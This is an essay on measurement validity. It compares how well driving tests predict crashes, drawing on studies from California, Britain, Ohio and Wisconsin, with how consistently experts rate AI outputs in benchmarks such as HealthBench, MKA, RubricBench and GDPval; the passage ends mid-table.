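In the year after the test, the accident rate was almost ten times lower among drivers who failed than among drivers who passed, most likely because few of those who failed were still driving. The drivers who failed had only one accident between them, and 96% of them had a suspended or revoked licence at some point in the six months after the test.

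The earlier records avoid this problem, and they show no relation between the test result and accidents (p = .78). The drivers who failed had received significantly fewer traffic tickets. Hagge concluded that the special test did not distinguish high-risk drivers from low-risk ones. His comparison has its own weakness, because every driver in it had been singled out for testing. As a group, they had more than two and a half times as many accidents as other Californians of the same age and sex, and some had to take the test because of an accident. If drivers can be sent to the test for either a poor record or a worrying illness, those with the illness may fail despite a fairly good record.

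AI developers can run into the same problem. If a company shows users only the answers that raters scored highly, it never finds out what harm the rejected answers would have done.

### Rare events and chance

Even if every candidate drove after the test, crashes would be a poor measure of how dangerous a driver is. Suppose half of all new drivers average 0.05 crashes a year and the other half average 0.15. The second group is three times as dangerous, yet by the Poisson formula 86% of them will have no crash in a given year, compared with 95% of the first group.

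Crash records have a reliability, just as test scores do. It is the share of the variation in crash counts that comes from lasting differences between drivers:

reliability = variance of drivers' true crash rates ÷ (variance of true crash rates + average crash rate)

The formula includes the average crash rate because, in a Poisson process, the variance due to chance equals the average. In this example, the variance of the true rates is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the average rate is 0.10, so the reliability of one year's records is .024. Even a test that sorted the two groups perfectly would have a correlation of .16 with crashes in the first year.

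Longer records are more reliable. In the example, reliability would reach .10 after about four and a half years. But by then the drivers may have changed, and their test scores are out of date.

The attenuation formula shows how much unreliable measurements weaken a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the crash record)

Suppose that the true correlation between driving ability, as the test measures it, and crash risk is .5, and that the crash record has a reliability of .10. California's ordinary road test had a net reliability of .60, so the observed correlation would be .5 × √(.60 × .10), or .12. The DPE had a net reliability of .78, which would raise the observed correlation only to .14. With a perfectly reliable test, it would be .16.

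Making the test more reliable was a real improvement, but few studies could detect the benefit in crash records. Researchers would need about 50,000 drivers for each test to have an 80% chance of showing that a correlation of .14 is higher than one of .12. So if a study finds no improvement in prediction after a better scoring form is introduced, that is only weak evidence that the form made no difference.

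However, the formula doesn't show that road tests measure something important, because the true correlation of .5 is an assumption. If we assume the same reliabilities as for California's ordinary test and crash records, the highest Army correlation, .03, would imply a true correlation of only .12. With unreliable data, the observed correlation can be low whether the true relation is strong or weak.

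### What drivers can do and what they choose to do

Psychologists distinguish between maximum performance, how well people do when they try their best, and typical performance, how they usually behave. A driving test measures something close to maximum performance, because the candidate knows an examiner is watching, wants to pass and has no friends in the car. Crashes happen during ordinary driving, when people may be late, tired or showing off.

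West and Hall (1998), in *Accident liability of novice drivers*, make a similar distinction between driving skill and driving style. Skill includes controlling the car and noticing hazards in time. Style is how people choose to drive, such as how fast they go and how closely they follow the car in front. West and Hall cite several studies that link accidents to "motivated bad driving", by which they mean a combination of speeding, impatience, carelessness, aggression and breaking the rules.

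West and Hall questioned 809 British learners under 20, and their instructors, before the learners took the test. They then asked those who passed at the first attempt about their accidents over the next year. Skill, confidence and hours of practice with family or friends were all associated with passing. Adjusted for mileage, accidents were more common among learners who were tolerant of bad driving or tended to break social rules elsewhere in life. They found only a small overlap between the factors that predicted passing and those that predicted accidents.

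Instructors' ratings of how carefully a learner made decisions predicted both passing and accidents. Their ratings of skill predicted accidents in the first six months but were not significant predictors over the whole year. Skill may matter most at first, while attitudes continue to matter. With so many measures and few accidents, though, some of these differences could be due to chance.

West and Hall also combined three ratings into one score: the learner's attitude to bad driving, the learner's forecast of their own safety and the instructor's forecast of how good a driver the learner would become. The quarter of drivers with the worst scores had five times as many accidents in the first six months as the quarter with the best. This figure is probably too high, because West and Hall used the same people to choose the ratings and to test the score. But it suggests that learners, and instructors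 who have watched them for many hours, know things about future driving that an examiner can't easily see in 40 minutes. If the answers decided who got a licence, learners would have a strong reason to answer differently.

Sex differences also suggest that the test result is not a good guide to crash risk. Men in Great Britain have passed the practical test more often than women in every year since 2007, by around five percentage points. Yet Smith and colleagues point out that new male drivers are more likely than new female drivers to be in a collision that injures someone.

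Smith and colleagues suggest that confidence may help men in the test. Women more often blame nerves for a failure, while men are more likely to fail for driving at an unsuitable speed or not slowing down at a pedestrian crossing. An examiner may see hesitation as a lack of skill, although a hesitant driver could be safer in everyday driving. Men may also drive more, which would expose them to more danger. The comparison between the sexes also does not rule out that the test predicts crashes within each sex. Smith and colleagues call for research on how test performance relates to later safety, which Baughan and Sexton had examined more than twenty years earlier.

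Phones can record some of what an examiner never sees. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) describes a pilot study in Washington State that used an app to record 2.2 million miles of driving by 1,089 teenagers. On average, the app logged 114 instances of phone use and 8 of speeding per 100 miles. The teenagers were distracted for almost six and a half minutes of each hour.

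The study also included detailed score sheets from 470 road tests. Two thirds of the candidates lost points for parallel parking, and more than half lost points for lane position and for reversing. Few candidates would pick up a phone with an examiner beside them, so a score sheet cannot capture phone use, which may be the most common dangerous habit in everyday driving. The app did not record entirely natural behavior either. The teenagers had installed it themselves, and because the recordings began during driver education, many of the trips must have been practice drives with an adult in the car.

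A little evidence suggests that being watched doesn't change how people drive. Ekström, Ruthberg and Van Der Maarel (2019), in *Investigating the viability of performing driving examinations in a simulated environment*, had 41 people drive through a simulated city. Some drove alone and others had company, and some believed the researchers would assess their driving. Neither having company nor expecting to be assessed had a significant effect. But with so few people, the study could have missed a large effect, and people in a simulator have no real reason to speed or answer a message.

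### Simulator tests and police records

Some researchers put more weight on skill than on style. *Simulator Pre-Screening of Underprepared Drivers Prior to Licensing On-Road Examination* cites studies that attribute most early crashes to inexperience, poor skills and inattention, and fewer to deliberate risk-taking. The distinction isn't always clear, since an inattentive driver may be unable to cope with a busy junction yet or may be reading a message. If skill is the main problem, a better measure of skill at licensing should predict crashes.

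In *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (2023), Elizabeth Walshe and colleagues linked police crash records with simulator results for 16,914 Ohio drivers under 25, who had used the simulator when they got their licences. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Virtual driving assessment predicts risk of crashing for newly licensed teen drivers*, the simulator presents common causes of serious crashes that would be impossible to include in a road test. Every driver faces the same hazards, and a computer scores their driving.

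The researchers sorted drivers into classes by how they drove and compared how soon drivers in each class first crashed. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much a characteristic raises or lowers the chance of a crash at any given moment among people who have not crashed yet. Drivers in the best class had a crash risk 10% below average (95% confidence interval 6% to 13%). Drivers in the worst class, who had major problems and drove dangerously, had a risk 11% above average (1% to 22%). The differences remained after adjusting for age, sex and neighborhood wealth.

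The Ohio data have an advantage over Baughan and Sexton's because the crashes came from police records instead of drivers' memories. McRae also used official records, but for far fewer drivers. Still, the effect in Ohio is small. If 10% of new drivers crashed in their first year, about 9% of the best class and 11% of the worst would crash. At those rates, an agency that refused licences to the worst class would turn away about eight people who would not have crashed for every one who would.

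The analysis also did not adjust for how much people drove, and the researchers recommend that future studies do so. As the British results show, adjusting for this could make the relation stronger or weaker. One of the researchers, Flaura Winston, also has an interest in the outcome. The hospital's announcement discloses that she helped invent the assessment and part-owns the company that markets it (republished by Medical Xpress, 2023).

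Age at licensing mattered at least as much as simulator performance. Drivers who got their licence at 18 had a crash risk 16% above average, a larger difference from the average than that of the worst simulator class. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, had already found that Ohio applicants aged 16 and 17 did better in the licensing tests than those aged 18 to 24. Ohio requires the younger applicants to take driver education and restricts their driving at first, but exempts applicants aged 18 and over from both. The younger applicants' better results may therefore owe more to this education and these restrictions than to anything an examiner or a simulator measured.

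## Do stricter or more reliable tests make drivers safer?

A driving test can reduce crashes even if its scores do not predict who will crash. Suppose new drivers would average 0.15 crashes a year if no test were required. Because they have to pass a test, they practise until they average 0.10 and all drive about equally well. Their scores then differ mostly by luck and predict almost nothing about who will crash, but the test has prevented a third of the crashes.

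Test scores might also predict crashes well even though the test prevents very few of them. This would happen if reckless people drove badly in the test, retook it until they passed, and then drove as they always had. To find out whether a test improves safety, researchers have to compare people who faced different tests, or no test, rather than high and low scorers on the same one.

A test can also prevent crashes by keeping people off the road. Masten (1998), in *Evaluation of the Referral Driving Performance Evaluation Program*, studied a stricter test that California introduced in 1996 for drivers referred because their fitness was in doubt. Those who passed and those who failed had similar accident rates over the previous three years, so the test did not seem to identify the more dangerous drivers, although differences in mileage could have hidden a real effect. But Masten estimated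 that it failed over 1,000 more drivers a year in southern California than the old test would have. Those who failed had three times the accident rate of the region's drivers in general, and he counted their removal as a safety gain. If they were no more dangerous than the drivers who passed, however, the state could have prevented as many accidents by taking the same number of referred drivers off the road at random.

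### California's comparison of two tests

California's planned road test, the DPE, was longer, stricter and more reliable than the ordinary one. In *An Evaluation of the Impact of California's Driving Performance Evaluation Road Test*, Gebers, Romanowicz and Hagge (1998) examined whether the DPE also led to fewer accidents.

Thirty offices in southern California had switched to the DPE, while northern offices had kept the ordinary test. The researchers studied people who applied for their first licence in the first half of 1993, before the switch, or in the first half of 1995, after it. They compared the change in accident rates between these two groups in the south with the change at 28 northern offices. Anything that affected the whole state, such as safer cars or a weaker economy, should have changed accident rates in both regions, so an extra improvement in the south would suggest that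 the DPE had reduced accidents.

| | South, 1993 | South, 1995 | North, 1993 | North, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Ordinary | DPE | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Applicants | 110,412 | 136,135 | 63,125 | 84,429 |
| Any accident within two years | 12.93% | 12.40% | 13.89% | 13.66% |
| Accident with injury or death | 4.29% | 4.18% | 4.41% | 4.32% |
| Traffic citation | 33.91% | 32.56% | 32.16% | 30.75% |

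Accidents fell in both regions, slightly more in the south. But the applicants differed too, so Gebers and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex, and the accident rate and income of the applicant's neighborhood. After adjustment, the odds of an accident (the probability of having one divided by the probability of not having one) were 1.04 times as high in 1993 as in 1995 in the south, and 1.03 times as high in the north. The DPE was therefore associated with an extra reduction of only about 1%. If it had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 62% of the time.

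The other outcomes were no more encouraging. For accidents with injury or death, which drivers are more likely to report, the ratio was 1.04 in both regions (p = .82). For citations, it was 1.10 in the south and 1.11 in the north (p = .58).

Gebers and colleagues could not assign the tests at random, so their conclusion depends on the assumption that accident rates in the two regions would have followed the same trend without the DPE. A change in policing or accident reporting in only one region could have hidden a benefit or created a false one. Still, the earlier records make the comparison much stronger than a simple contrast between north and south. Offices with high accident rates in the first period tended to have high rates in the second (r = .79), so the 1993 figures were a good baseline.

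### How large an effect the study could have missed

The study included 394,101 applicants, far more than most studies of driving tests, but it could still have missed a small benefit. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of almost 5% in the odds of an accident to an increase of 3%. A study of this size had about an 80% chance of detecting a 5% reduction but less than a 20% chance of detecting a 2% reduction.

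Gebers and colleagues reported a much more favorable figure, a 99% chance of detecting a "2% standardized effect". They had divided the effect by the estimated error in their model, so this does not mean 2% fewer accidents. A true 2% reduction would have meant about 340 fewer southern applicants having an accident in two years. The researchers acknowledged that even a very small reduction would have justified the DPE's cost.

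The DPE should have prevented a few accidents by delaying licences, even if it taught nobody anything. Gebers and colleagues counted accidents from the day people applied, not the day they got a licence, so that their results would include any accidents prevented by delaying dangerous drivers. The average time from application to licence rose from 2.89 to 3.43 months in the south and hardly changed in the north, so southern applicants had about 2.5% less time to drive alone during the two years. If accidents were spread evenly over that time, the delay alone would have prevented about 2.5% of them, more than the 1% reduction the researchers found. The result gives no sign that southern drivers were safer once they had their licences, although it is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

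The delay also makes it unlikely that examiners had gone back to giving easy passes. The researchers put more emphasis on the difference between skill in a test and everyday driving.

Only one earlier study had compared how different road tests for new drivers affected accidents. In 1978, Ratz randomly assigned three tests to nine California offices, three offices for each test. One was the standard test, another was the same but with a higher pass mark, and the third emphasized safety-related skills. Applicants who took the third had 12% fewer accidents than the others, after adjustment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gebers and colleagues note that it would have been highly significant if Ratz had treated every driver as an independent observation. He was right not to, because drivers from one office share the same roads and traffic, and the three offices that gave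 the third test could easily have been in safer areas by chance.

Gebers and colleagues concluded that it was hard to justify extending the full DPE to the whole state. The department had already shortened it and dropped freeway driving to save money. They still recommended the DPE's scoring procedures for every office because these made the test more reliable and covered driving skills better, though their abstract recommends the DPE itself. Recommending the scoring procedures is reasonable even if fairer tests do not prevent accidents, because an applicant's licence should not depend on which examiner is free.

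### Practice as the purpose of the test

Raymond Peck, the department's research chief, had argued in 1994 that correlations with accidents are the wrong standard for judging a road test. Learners practise because they have to pass, and many who fail practise more and try again. This makes new drivers better and more alike, which weakens any correlation between scores and accidents. A test's scores might therefore predict accidents poorly partly because the test gets people to prepare.

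This argument concerns consequential validity, which is whether using a test has its intended effect. It would also apply to AI if developers fixed dangerous behavior before release because they expected a safety evaluation, even if the evaluation did not rank the finished systems accurately.

Peck's argument is logically sound, but it is convenient for a licensing agency, which could use it to dismiss any weak correlation. A useless test would also produce weak correlations. Supporting the argument requires separate evidence that people practise more because of the test and that the extra practice prevents crashes.

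California's results do not show whether stricter or more reliable tests make drivers safer. The DPE was harder to pass, so it should have encouraged more practice, but nobody measured how much applicants practised. The two-week delay could reflect extra lessons or simply a wait for another appointment. Both regions also required a test, and most of the incentive to practise may come from having any test. Gebers and colleagues stressed that their findings do not mean a road test has no safety value.

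Peck proposed a more decisive experiment, in which a state would exempt a large random sample of drivers from the test, or a place without a test would introduce one. If the test makes people safer, the tested group should have fewer accidents. To confirm that practice is the reason, researchers would also need to record how much each group practised before driving alone. They would need to count crashes both from the date of application and from the date of the licence, to separate the effect of driving better from the effect of starting to drive later. If they assigned the test by office, they would need many more offices than Ratz had.

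There is some evidence that assessment before licensing can help. Claims Journal's *Teens Who Receive Challenging Road Tests May Be Less Prone to Crashes* (2018) describes research at the University of Alabama at Birmingham in which teenagers who took a demanding on-road assessment near the end of their time as learners had an estimated 53% lower crash risk than participants who did not. This is far larger than any effect of the DPE that would be consistent with the California figures. But the teenagers took the assessment in addition to the licence test, so the result does not show what a stricter licence test would do.

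Voluntary schemes have done less well. In a British trial, researchers offered learners and new drivers aids such as a logbook and training in spotting hazards. According to the Transport Research Laboratory's *Driver2020 Summary of Findings*, none of them reduced collisions, and only 3% to 16% of participants engaged with what they were offered. A compulsory test has an advantage here because learners must take it to get a licence.

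### Britain's 2017 reform

In December 2017, DVSA changed the British test partly to influence how people practise. It extended the independent driving section to 20 minutes, had most candidates follow a satnav, changed the reversing exercises and added a safety question for candidates to answer while driving. The agency hoped learners and instructors would spend more time on varied roads, including the fast ones where most fatal collisions happen.

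TRL had tried out the new test in 2015 and 2016, in research with about 4,300 learners. DVSA's *The driving test trial* (2017) summarizes the results. The new test was no harder to pass. People who passed it had about the same self-reported collision risk in their first six months as people who passed the old one, whether TRL measured risk by how many drivers had a collision or by collisions per 1,000 miles.

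The trial gave only weak evidence on whether the reform would change how learners practise, because the same instructors prepared learners for both tests. The two groups trained in much the same way, except that those taking the new test practised more with a satnav. Both groups drove slightly more on country roads and dual carriageways than learners elsewhere, and both later reported slightly fewer near-collisions. The new test itself cannot explain these differences, since the group that took the old test showed them too, but instructors' preparation for the new test might.

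After the reform, DVSA surveyed people who had taken the new test. *Driving test changes in 2017* reports that DVSA invited 227,511 people and kept 17,016 responses. Among respondents taught only by professional instructors, 44.1% had spent more than four hours on country roads, compared with 37.1% of an earlier TRL group. For fast dual carriageways, the figures were 50.2% and 46.5%.

Part of this increase may be due to extra practice, because more than half of DVSA's respondents had taken a test before, while TRL's group included only people taking their first. But extra practice would not explain why the share who had spent more than four hours in quiet residential areas fell from 72.8% to 67.6%. Learners may also have shifted some of their time to more demanding roads, as DVSA intended.

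The survey is much less informative about safety. About 2,200 new drivers answered a second questionnaire six months after passing, and 12.6% of them reported at least one collision. DVSA compared this group with TRL's earlier drivers twice and got opposite results. A larger share of the new group reported no collisions in one comparison (87.4% against 85.2%), but a larger share also reported at least one in the other (12.6% against 9%).

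The likely reason is that 5.9% of the drivers in the first comparison group had not driven, and DVSA did not count them among those with no collisions. Including them raises the 85.2% to 91.1%, which fits the 9% in the second comparison. Reported collisions were therefore probably more common after the reform. This does not show that the reform made driving more dangerous, because the respondents had volunteered, 70% were women, and DVSA had no group taking the old test at the same time. Neither the trial nor the survey used police crash records, so Britain has little evidence on whether the reform made driving safer or more dangerous.

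### American states without a road test

In 2020, the pandemic led at least five American states to suspend the test required for a driving licence. Gebers and colleagues had thought law and ethics would prevent any study in which some drivers got a licence without a test. The Network for Public Health Law's *Adjustments in Novice Driver Licensing Processes during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) describes what happened in three of those states.

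Wisconsin's program lasted longest, from May 2020 to the end of 2023, and authorized about 172,000 waivers. Applicants aged 16 and 17 could skip the test if they had completed driver education and 50 hours of supervised practice, had gone six months without a traffic violation, and had the approval of a parent or other sponsor. The Wisconsin broadcaster WTAQ reported that 87% of those eligible took the waiver. The head of the state's licensing agency said that teenagers who took the test had a 6% higher crash rate and a 19% higher conviction rate than those who skipped it. In TMJ4's later report, the agency put the difference at 18% for crashes and convictions and said the data made "a compelling case" for a permanent program.

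The comparison cannot support that conclusion. Teenagers could not get a waiver if they had a recent violation or, according to FOX 9's *Wisconsin pilot program launches for teen drivers to waive road test*, if they had already failed a road test. Some parents may also have refused to approve a waiver for a child who drove badly. The tested group therefore included more of the drivers likely to crash, whether or not the test made anyone safer. Wisconsin DOT (2023), the state's transportation department, reported "no negative effect on driver safety" but did not say what would have happened if everyone had taken the test.

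Wisconsin's test had screened out few teenagers. FOX 9 reports that 98% of drivers under 18 had passed on their first or second attempt. Any safety benefit must therefore have come mainly from making teenagers practise or wait. The waiver may have preserved much of that benefit by requiring 50 hours of supervised driving, if parents reported the hours honestly.

Researchers at the University of North Carolina expected teenagers to practise less without a test to prepare for. The pandemic makes this prediction hard to check. They also pointed out that teenagers had fewer opportunities to practise in the same months that their state dropped the test. A rise in crashes per new driver could have come from either change, and lighter traffic could have hidden such a rise.

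Mississippi permanently abolished its road test in July 2020 and instead asked parents of younger applicants to confirm 50 hours of practice. A before-and-after comparison there could continue well beyond the pandemic. However, the state's public safety commissioner said the old test mostly involved driving around a parking lot and parking, so even a good study would reveal little about the value of a demanding test. Georgia waived its road test for less than two weeks, and the more than 20,000 people who used the waiver later had to take a test by the end of September 2020.

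The Network gives no crash figures for Mississippi or Georgia. *Examining the Driver Licensing System and Practices for Teen Drivers in NC* (Owens, Carter and colleagues, 2026) found that Mississippi was still the only state that required no road test for teenagers. The accompanying policy brief, the UNC Highway Safety Research Center's *Safety Impacts of Graduated Driver Licensing Process Changes*, reported no scientific evidence on whether states that test new drivers have better safety outcomes than states that do not. Researchers could get some evidence by comparing crashes among all new teenage drivers in Wisconsin, tested or not, with crashes among new teenage drivers in a similar state that kept its test. The comparison would cover the periods before 2020, during Wisconsin's waiver, and after its test returned in 2024.

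## How consistently do experts rate AI outputs?

Experts who rate an AI system's written answer all read the same text, whereas two driving examiners in one car don't see quite the same drive. When the experts disagree, the cause is either the raters or their instructions. In some studies experts agree almost perfectly about AI outputs, but physicians grading medical answers have agreed about as poorly as the Norwegian examiners did, even though the physicians read identical answers.

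### Physicians grading medical answers

OpenAI's HealthBench comes with a file of physicians' grades. Each case in the file pairs one AI answer with one written criterion, which a physician marks as met or not met. The 34 criteria cover, for example, whether the answer refers an emergency to the right place or asks for necessary information. OpenAI's researchers attributed disagreement among the physicians to many causes, including ambiguous criteria and differences in specialty and risk tolerance. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to measure how much each cause contributes in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*.

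The analysis covered all 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians in the file. Nearly all cases (94%) had exactly two graders. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, and 22% of all pairs of physicians who graded the same case disagreed.

Much of the physicians' 78% agreement would be expected by chance, because they marked 77% of criteria as met. Two physicians who each marked 77% of criteria as met at random would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of the time. The physicians actually disagreed 22% of the time, so kappa is 1 − 0.22 ÷ 0.35, or about .38. The Norwegian examiners who watched the same drive had a kappa of .42.

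Harsh and lenient physicians were not the main problem. Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then fitted a model that divides each verdict into parts:

verdict = overall average + physician's leniency + how easy the criterion is to meet + residual

Differences in leniency between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance. On this estimate, two physicians picked at random would differ in their pass rates by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 15 to 19 points between examiners in the same Californian office. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, overall disagreement hardly changed. Retraining the harshest raters could therefore make driving tests more consistent but would do little for HealthBench.

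### How much of the variance is disagreement?

The criteria accounted for another 15.8% of the variance, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret this residual as noise, made up of physicians' differing reactions to particular cases and each physician's inconsistency from one occasion to the next. They conclude that most of the limit on agreement is inherent in the task.

But the residual includes differences between cases as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the individual case. If every physician agrees that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, the two verdicts still differ. Neither the physician nor the criterion explains that difference, so it goes into the residual. The residual would have been large even if all 186 physicians had agreed about every case.

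The rate of disagreement lets us separate the two components. When verdicts are 0 or 1, the variance between physicians grading the same case is half the share of pairs that disagree, which here is 0.22 ÷ 2 = 0.11. The total variance is 0.181, so disagreement of all kinds accounts for about 60.9% of it. Subtracting the 2.4% due to leniency leaves 58.5% for disagreement about particular cases. The rest of the residual, 23.3%, comes from differences between answers that the physicians agreed about.

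| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physicians' leniency | 2.4% |
| Some criteria being easier to meet than others | 15.8% |
| Differences between answers that physicians agree about | about 23.3% |
| Disagreement about particular cases | about 58.5% |

Disagreement is still the largest component, but it is well below 81.8%. The table also shows that the kappa of .38 somewhat overstates how well physicians agree on which answers are better, because part of it comes from their agreement that some criteria are easier to meet than others. For different answers judged on the same criterion, chance-corrected agreement is 23.3 ÷ (23.3 + 60.9), or about .28.

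Nobody knows how often these physicians would disagree with their own earlier grades, because no physician in the file graded the same case twice, as in a driving retest. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are as inconsistent when they grade AI answers, much of their apparent disagreement with colleagues comes from inconsistency in each physician's own grading.

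### Borderline answers and missing information

Learner drivers with an even chance of passing get the least consistent test results, and ratings of borderline AI answers seem to be inconsistent too. Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by its share of favorable verdicts. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases where that share was below half, but on only 1.9% where it was above 94%.

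Some of this pattern is circular. If two physicians split on a case, half the verdicts are favorable, so the disagreement makes the answer look borderline. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore repeated the analysis with a measure of quality that left out each case's own verdicts. Physicians still disagreed more on borderline answers, but quality now explained only about 3% of the variation in whether they split.

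In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (Tang, Ambrose and Cheng, 2026), four physics instructors and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 20 handwritten exam solutions to a problem about a thrown stone. GPT-4o's total scores agreed with the instructors' about as closely as the instructors' scores agreed with each other. Agreement was highest for very good and very poor solutions and lower for those in the middle, where markers had to decide how much credit to give for partly correct reasoning.

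Developers cannot easily predict which medical cases physicians will disagree on. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to do so from features such as answer length and the wording of the criterion. Given one case where physicians disagreed and one where they were unanimous, their best model of this kind would pick out the disagreement 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that used the full text did no better than guessing. In practice, finding out whether physicians will disagree about an answer requires asking several of them.

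Missing information was one of the few factors clearly related to disagreement. A separate group of physicians had sorted some of the questions by whether the user had left out something important or whether medicine offers no certain answer.

| Type of question | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

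Uncertainty in the medical evidence made no detectable difference to how often physicians agreed. Physicians can agree that the evidence is inconclusive and that a good answer should admit it. They have a harder time agreeing on how to handle a question that leaves out relevant details. If someone asks how much of a painkiller to take without giving their age or other medicines, one physician may want the answer to ask for those details first, while another may accept a standard dose with a warning.

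Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that benchmark designers could reduce disagreement by adding the information missing from some questions. This inference is reasonable, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Questions with missing information may also have criteria that are harder to judge, and the analysis apparently did not hold the criteria fixed. Researchers could test the idea by adding the missing details to a random half of the questions. Even if this reduced disagreement, designers might not want to fill every gap, since real patients leave things out and a good medical assistant has to notice. The type of question also explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

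### Shared criteria and personal ones

Experts agree far more closely when the criteria require little judgment. MKA, a Google DeepMind benchmark, tests AI agents on professional tasks that involve images such as floor plans, circuit diagrams and X-rays. Most tasks require a finished file, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently graded one file for each of 50 tasks. They marked each criterion as pass or fail without knowing which model had produced the file.

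Pairs of experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time, and kappa was .996. Singh and colleagues expected this because MKA's criteria are factual checks that specify the value the file should contain, how far it may deviate, and which fields or formatting the task requires. The study also covered only the more heavily weighted criteria, which make up about half of the total. Agreement might be lower on minor points of formatting, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion.

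Grading business case studies gave a very different result. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from cases that business schools use for teaching. To check its automatic scores, they had three people with experience grading such cases mark the same ten AI answers. The graders had the same case, question and model solution from the instructor's notes, but each wrote their own criteria before seeing the answer.

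Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and one answer received scores ranging from 0% to 100%. Graders can disagree this much even when each applies their own criteria correctly. Suppose the answer to a case about a firm considering the German market gives a careful financial analysis and recommends waiting. A grader whose criteria all concern the quality of the analysis could give it full marks, while one whose criteria are all steps for entering the market could give it none.

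MKA and the business cases differ in more than who wrote the criteria. It is easier to judge whether a spreadsheet contains the right total than whether a strategy is sound, and ten answers are too few for a precise estimate. Physicians in HealthBench applied identical criteria and still disagreed often, so sharing a list of criteria is not enough to make ratings consistent. Raters agree almost perfectly when the criteria already contain the answer and they only have to compare the output with it.

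Tang and colleagues found a smaller improvement in consistency. In their first round, the instructors rated six skills across the whole solution, each on a four-point scale. In the second, they used a checklist that gave points for particular steps in each part of the problem. However, the two rounds used different sets of ten solutions, and the instructors had more practice by the second, so the checklist may not explain all of the improvement.

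### Who writes the rubric

The near-perfect agreement in MKA doesn't show that the criteria are right. One expert solved each task, decided what a good result should contain and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 5. A second expert in the same occupation reviewed the task. Other people had therefore made most of the difficult judgments before the three raters began. If the first expert had misread a floor plan, all three raters could agree that a correct file was wrong. They might notice the mistake, though, because they could see the original documents.

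Someone else might also have written a different rubric. The business graders' lists suggest how different it could be, although MKA's rubric writers worked on more factual tasks. To measure this, researchers would need to have two experts independently write rubrics for the same task, and then to score the same files with each rubric. The agreement between the two scores would show how far a result depends on who wrote the rubric, which the 99.8% figure does not measure.

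*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the rubric can matter more than the person who applies it. It uses 1,147 pairs of AI answers from existing datasets that already recorded which answer people preferred. Annotators wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. For a random sample of 100 pairs, two other annotators and one of Google's Gemini models each chose the better answer, using either the human-written criteria or criteria that Gemini had generated.

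| Who chose | With human-written criteria | With generated criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 92% correct | 61% correct |
| Gemini | 83% correct | 54% correct |

Random guessing would score 50%. Replacing the human-written rubric with a generated one lowered the annotators' score by 31 points, while replacing the annotators with Gemini lowered the score by only 9 points when the rubric was good. With 100 pairs, each figure is uncertain by several points, but the difference between the rubrics is too large to be due to chance.

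For example, one user wrote, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The generated criteria checked the arithmetic, so they favored an answer that assumed 3%. Missing information also caused problems in HealthBench, but here the rubric specified how to handle it before anyone graded an answer.

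Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI judges fail more at writing criteria than at applying them. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary prompts, because the researchers deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. "Correct" also means only that a choice matched the previously recorded preference, which itself came from people.

The researchers also found that the best of five methods for generating rubrics recovered only 54% of the human-written criteria. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how many criteria two people would share. The annotators wrote their drafts in pairs, and a senior reviewer kept the points they agreed on, so the final rubric may have left out many criteria that one of the two considered important.

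### Choosing the better piece of work

Raters can avoid rubrics by comparing two pieces of work and choosing the better one. OpenAI used this method for *GDPval*, a set of tasks from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experts in each occupation compared unlabeled work by AI models and a human professional, taking over an hour per comparison on average. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

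If experts preferred the human's work and the AI's equally often and never declared a tie, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be .42. If they preferred the human's work in two out of three comparisons, chance agreement would rise to 56% and kappa would fall to about .35. Either way, agreement was similar to that of the HealthBench physicians.

GDPval and MKA tasks both require the kind of files that professionals produce at work, but experts agreed 71% of the time on GDPval and 99.8% on MKA. The most likely reason is that the experts answered different questions. A GDPval expert had to weigh accuracy against layout, style and relevance, and two experts who notice the same strengths and weaknesses can weigh them differently. Some GDPval experts may also have recognized the AI's work, since Patwardhan and colleagues note that one model occasionally referred to itself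 by name. Their opinion of AI in general could then have influenced their choice.

Experts have rated more consistently when following a detailed procedure, even on politically sensitive questions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, an evaluation organization, assesses AI answers about the news. Senior experts developed the standards through long interviews. Two other experts then applied them, and the researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

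To judge neutrality, the experts followed a flowchart that starts with the type of question. If a user asks for an argument in favor of a policy, for example, a one-sided answer counts as neutral because the user requested it. Alpha for neutrality was .72. The experts also classified each answer they judged not neutral as leaning left, right or neither. Alpha for that classification was .65, just below the researchers' minimum of .67.

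The studies in the next table use different statistics, but all of them can be read roughly like kappa.

| Benchmark | What the experts decided | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
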